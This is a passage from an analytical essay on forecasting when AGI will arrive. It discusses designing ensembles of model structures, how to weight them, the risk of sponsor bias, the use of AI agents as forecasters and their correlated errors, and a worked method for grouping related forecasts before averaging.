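Sarma and colleagues recommend several parts of a designed ensemble but don't propose a complete one. They want independent researchers to replicate biological anchors and find out which parameters most affect the date it forecasts. They also call for competing models with different structural assumptions, a public record of the assumptions in each leading model, and "red teams" that construct scenarios in which the forecasts fail. Universities, governments, civil society and international partners would share the work, and forecasting institutions would be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

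They also want to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex-systems researchers. The panel's results are a reason to doubt that adding these professions alone would widen the range of forecasts. But building a model is different from answering a survey, and an economist's model might include factors that a computer scientist would leave out.

The recommendations don't include a list of the structures funders should cover. Grants for "methodological diversity" would probably produce a larger and more varied collection, but its contents would still depend on what people applied to build. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives very soon, most of their research programme will come too late to matter. They would start anyway, because building it unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than not having it when it was needed.

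### Objections to designing the set

Designers can vary only the structures they think of, and they may miss a lot. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment by Bertran and colleagues, who used a fixed list of categories to sort the choices made by AI data analysts. About a third of 1,120 items didn't fit any category, and in one example an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Designers could reserve a few places for models whose structures aren't on their list, but they should report those results separately because volunteers would have chosen the structures.

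Another worry is that equal coverage gives too much space to implausible models. Suppose there are only two structures, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 5% chance. The first gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and the second gives 10%. The plain average is 35%, but weighting by plausibility gives 57.5%. This objection applies only to averaging the results equally, so both structures can still be modelled, but somebody has to supply the weights.

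Track records can't yet supply weights for the structures. Higgins and colleagues made four imperfect models of a simple chaotic system, which let them generate as many outcomes as they liked. When each archive held 2,048 past forecasts and their outcomes, the best weights were almost the same in every archive. When each held 40, roughly what seasonal forecasters have, the weights varied widely, and useful models often got a weight of zero. Forecasters of AGI have no outcomes from which to estimate weights. The organisers should therefore publish the results for each structure and let readers apply their own weights. If they exclude a structure as absurd, they should do so before anyone knows what date it gives.

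A single sponsor could also recreate the selection that the design was meant to remove, because whoever writes the list of choices has more influence than any forecaster. Leaving interruptions off the list would cut the 16 combinations to eight, even if every remaining model were built honestly and well. One safeguard is to have several sponsors who disagree about AI, each able to add choices but not to delete another's. Some selection would remain, because every sponsor would still be an organisation that cares enough about AGI to pay for forecasts of it.

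### AI systems as modellers

Cost used to be a good reason not to attempt this. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He points out that asking people to forecast 2^10 branches, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no variables, would be crazy, but having AI do it may only cost somewhat more.

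AI could help with the structures as well as the numbers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that language models may be able to propose mechanisms and identify an argument's assumptions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) treats AI agents assigned different outlooks as a cheap, controllable substitute for a varied group of human analysts.

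Adding agents doesn't necessarily add structures, however. *When AI Analysts Disagree* had 150 agents based on Anthropic's Claude Code test the same six hypotheses on the same stock market data. Their estimates differed mostly because of a few choices of method. A single choice could explain nearly all of the variation, and agents that made the same choice got similar results. Organisers would therefore learn more by assigning each agent a method than by adding another hundred agents and letting them choose.

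Agents from different companies may also share errors. Spiro found strongly correlated errors in three language models and suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes. Across five topics, the models' errors also followed nearly the same pattern as those of human forecasters before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that the models learned human biases. Five topics are too few to be confident of this, but if Spiro is right, AI forecasts would partly repeat the human forecasts they were supposed to supplement.

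Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This pattern has exceptions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but excluding it lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two were nearly interchangeable. These are small differences from a single tournament, and the researchers work for a company that sells AI forecasts.

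Correlation between the agents would not prevent a designed ensemble from containing different model structures, because an agent can build a model with weak feedback whatever date it would forecast itself. Shared errors would still affect the parameter ranges and the choice of data, and the agents might all leave out the same things. Human teams could check for this by building a random sample of the same models and comparing the results.

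AI is also less reliable on the conditional questions that a design needs, such as "if today's methods are not enough, when will AGI arrive?" About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers there are now testing AI with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that they can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. AI is also weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and he lists this among their failures.

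### What a reader can do now

Someone with an undesigned set of forecasts can still record where each one came from before averaging anything. A short record of five prominent forecasts might look like this:

| Forecast and central date | Target and condition | Origin | Main inputs | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2047 | Every task, better and cheaper than people; no disruption to science | Survey organised by AI Impacts | Researchers' judgement in 2023 | Not stated |
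| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2050 | Most non-physical work; assumes AGI before 2100 | Panel with Open Philanthropy funding | Experts' judgement in 2026 | Not stated |
| Metaculus, 2030 | One system that passes four tests | Platform with Open Philanthropy funding | Public judgement in 2026 | Not stated |
| Biological anchors with recent trends, about 2030 | Transformative AI | Model written at Open Philanthropy | Computing power, spending, algorithms | Existing methods, weak feedback |
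| AI Futures Project, 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher; nobody slows progress | Private donors | Time horizons, revenue, research speed-up, overall judgement | Existing methods, strong feedback |

Each row has a different target, so averaging the five dates makes no sense. Three of the forecasts are connected to the same funder. Three don't state a structure, so a reader can't tell whether those three represent anything the two models leave out.

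When several forecasts do share a target, the record shows which ones to group. Suppose a reader has seven dates for the same event. Five come from versions of one model and average 2031, and the other two, from unrelated models, are 2045 and 2060. The average of all seven is 2037. Averaging the five first, and then averaging the three models' dates, gives 2045. The first figure may still be more accurate, since the model with five versions may be popular because it is good. But the eight-year gap comes entirely from how the reader counts the five related forecasts, so anyone who reports one average should also report the other.

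The reader can then remove each group in turn to see how much the answer changes, and list beside the answer the futures that none of the models includes. If every model assumes that nothing interrupts AI development, the average is a forecast for a world without interruptions, and its label should include that condition.
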